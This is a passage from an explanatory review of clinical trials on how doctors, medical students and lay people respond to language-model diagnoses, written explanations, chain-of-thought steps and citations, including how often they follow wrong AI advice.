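These correlations are uncertain because each is based on 30 answers. The researchers calculated 45 correlations and eight looked significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The lay people were also young, averaging about 25 years old. The answers contained few obvious errors, and the physicians flagged a made-up fact in only one of their 450 ratings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether lay people would trust a dangerous answer.

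The study describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, logic and completeness, which don't show how the model reached its answer.

### Trials with doctors and students

A suggestion can mislead a doctor even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

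An explanation could help a doctor notice a wrong suggestion or make it more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of models that give second opinions, cites two earlier studies that point to the second possibility. In one, physicians were more likely to agree with a model's diagnoses when they saw explanations, even though the explanations contained errors. In the other, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

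Newer trials have used explanations written by language models. None of those described here gave readers a reasoning model's trace, so they can't show what a doctor would do with one.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing whether readers can catch wrong answers from written steps. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, which included scans. One group worked without help. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a chain of thought that led to a diagnosis. The steps were part of GPT-4's ordinary response, since it isn't a reasoning model.

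| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Gain over no help (points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25.0 to 30.6 |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65 | 2.5 | 63.3 to 80.0 |
| Chain of thought | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

For the ranked list, the first and last columns count only the top diagnosis. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.

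Radiologists who read the chain of thought scored highest, 7.2 points above those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote steps, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The researchers looked separately at the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three versions or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the diagnosis, and the steps had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the steps.

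The last column shows that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the steps as without them. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. The ranked list, by contrast, seems to have made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. These figures rest on very few cases, because GPT-4 got only four of the 20 wrong with steps and five without.

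Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Explanations could therefore harm these students' accuracy without measurably helping it, although a real model would presumably give far more correct explanations than misleading ones.

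Training in AI use doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious mistakes into the other group's suggestions.

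In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) reports that the group with flawed suggestions scored 76% and the other group 90%. Ashoo says the training made no difference, but every participant had taken it, so the trial shows only that it didn't fully protect them. No group received wrong diagnoses without explanations, so the trial also can't show how much the explanations contributed.

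Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians checked medical information from GPT-4o for false statements. They found only 15.8% of them, and did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The calculation from Savage and colleagues' figures assumed that a doctor spots every flaw in a rationale, so it is far too optimistic if doctors miss this many errors. But the encounters were simulated, and specialists might do better than junior clinicians.

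### Citations, and who answers first

Some medical systems cite sources for their answers. A doctor can check these citations without knowing how the model reached its answer, though they aren't reasoning steps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help, using a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Working alone, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers.

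Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did.

On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It therefore makes sense to trust a supported answer, but doing so misled physicians when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

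The study wasn't a randomised trial, and every physician saw citations. Some may have judged the citations more favourably because they already found CORA's answer convincing, in which case the citations didn't change their minds. A trial that randomly showed or hid the citations could test whether the citations themselves had an effect.

The physicians in this study had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians and lay people both deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Among physicians, deference was especially strong when they saw the model's explanation first. Doctors might therefore abandon right answers more often than Chanda and colleagues found if their clinic's software shows the model's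 answer as soon as they open the record.
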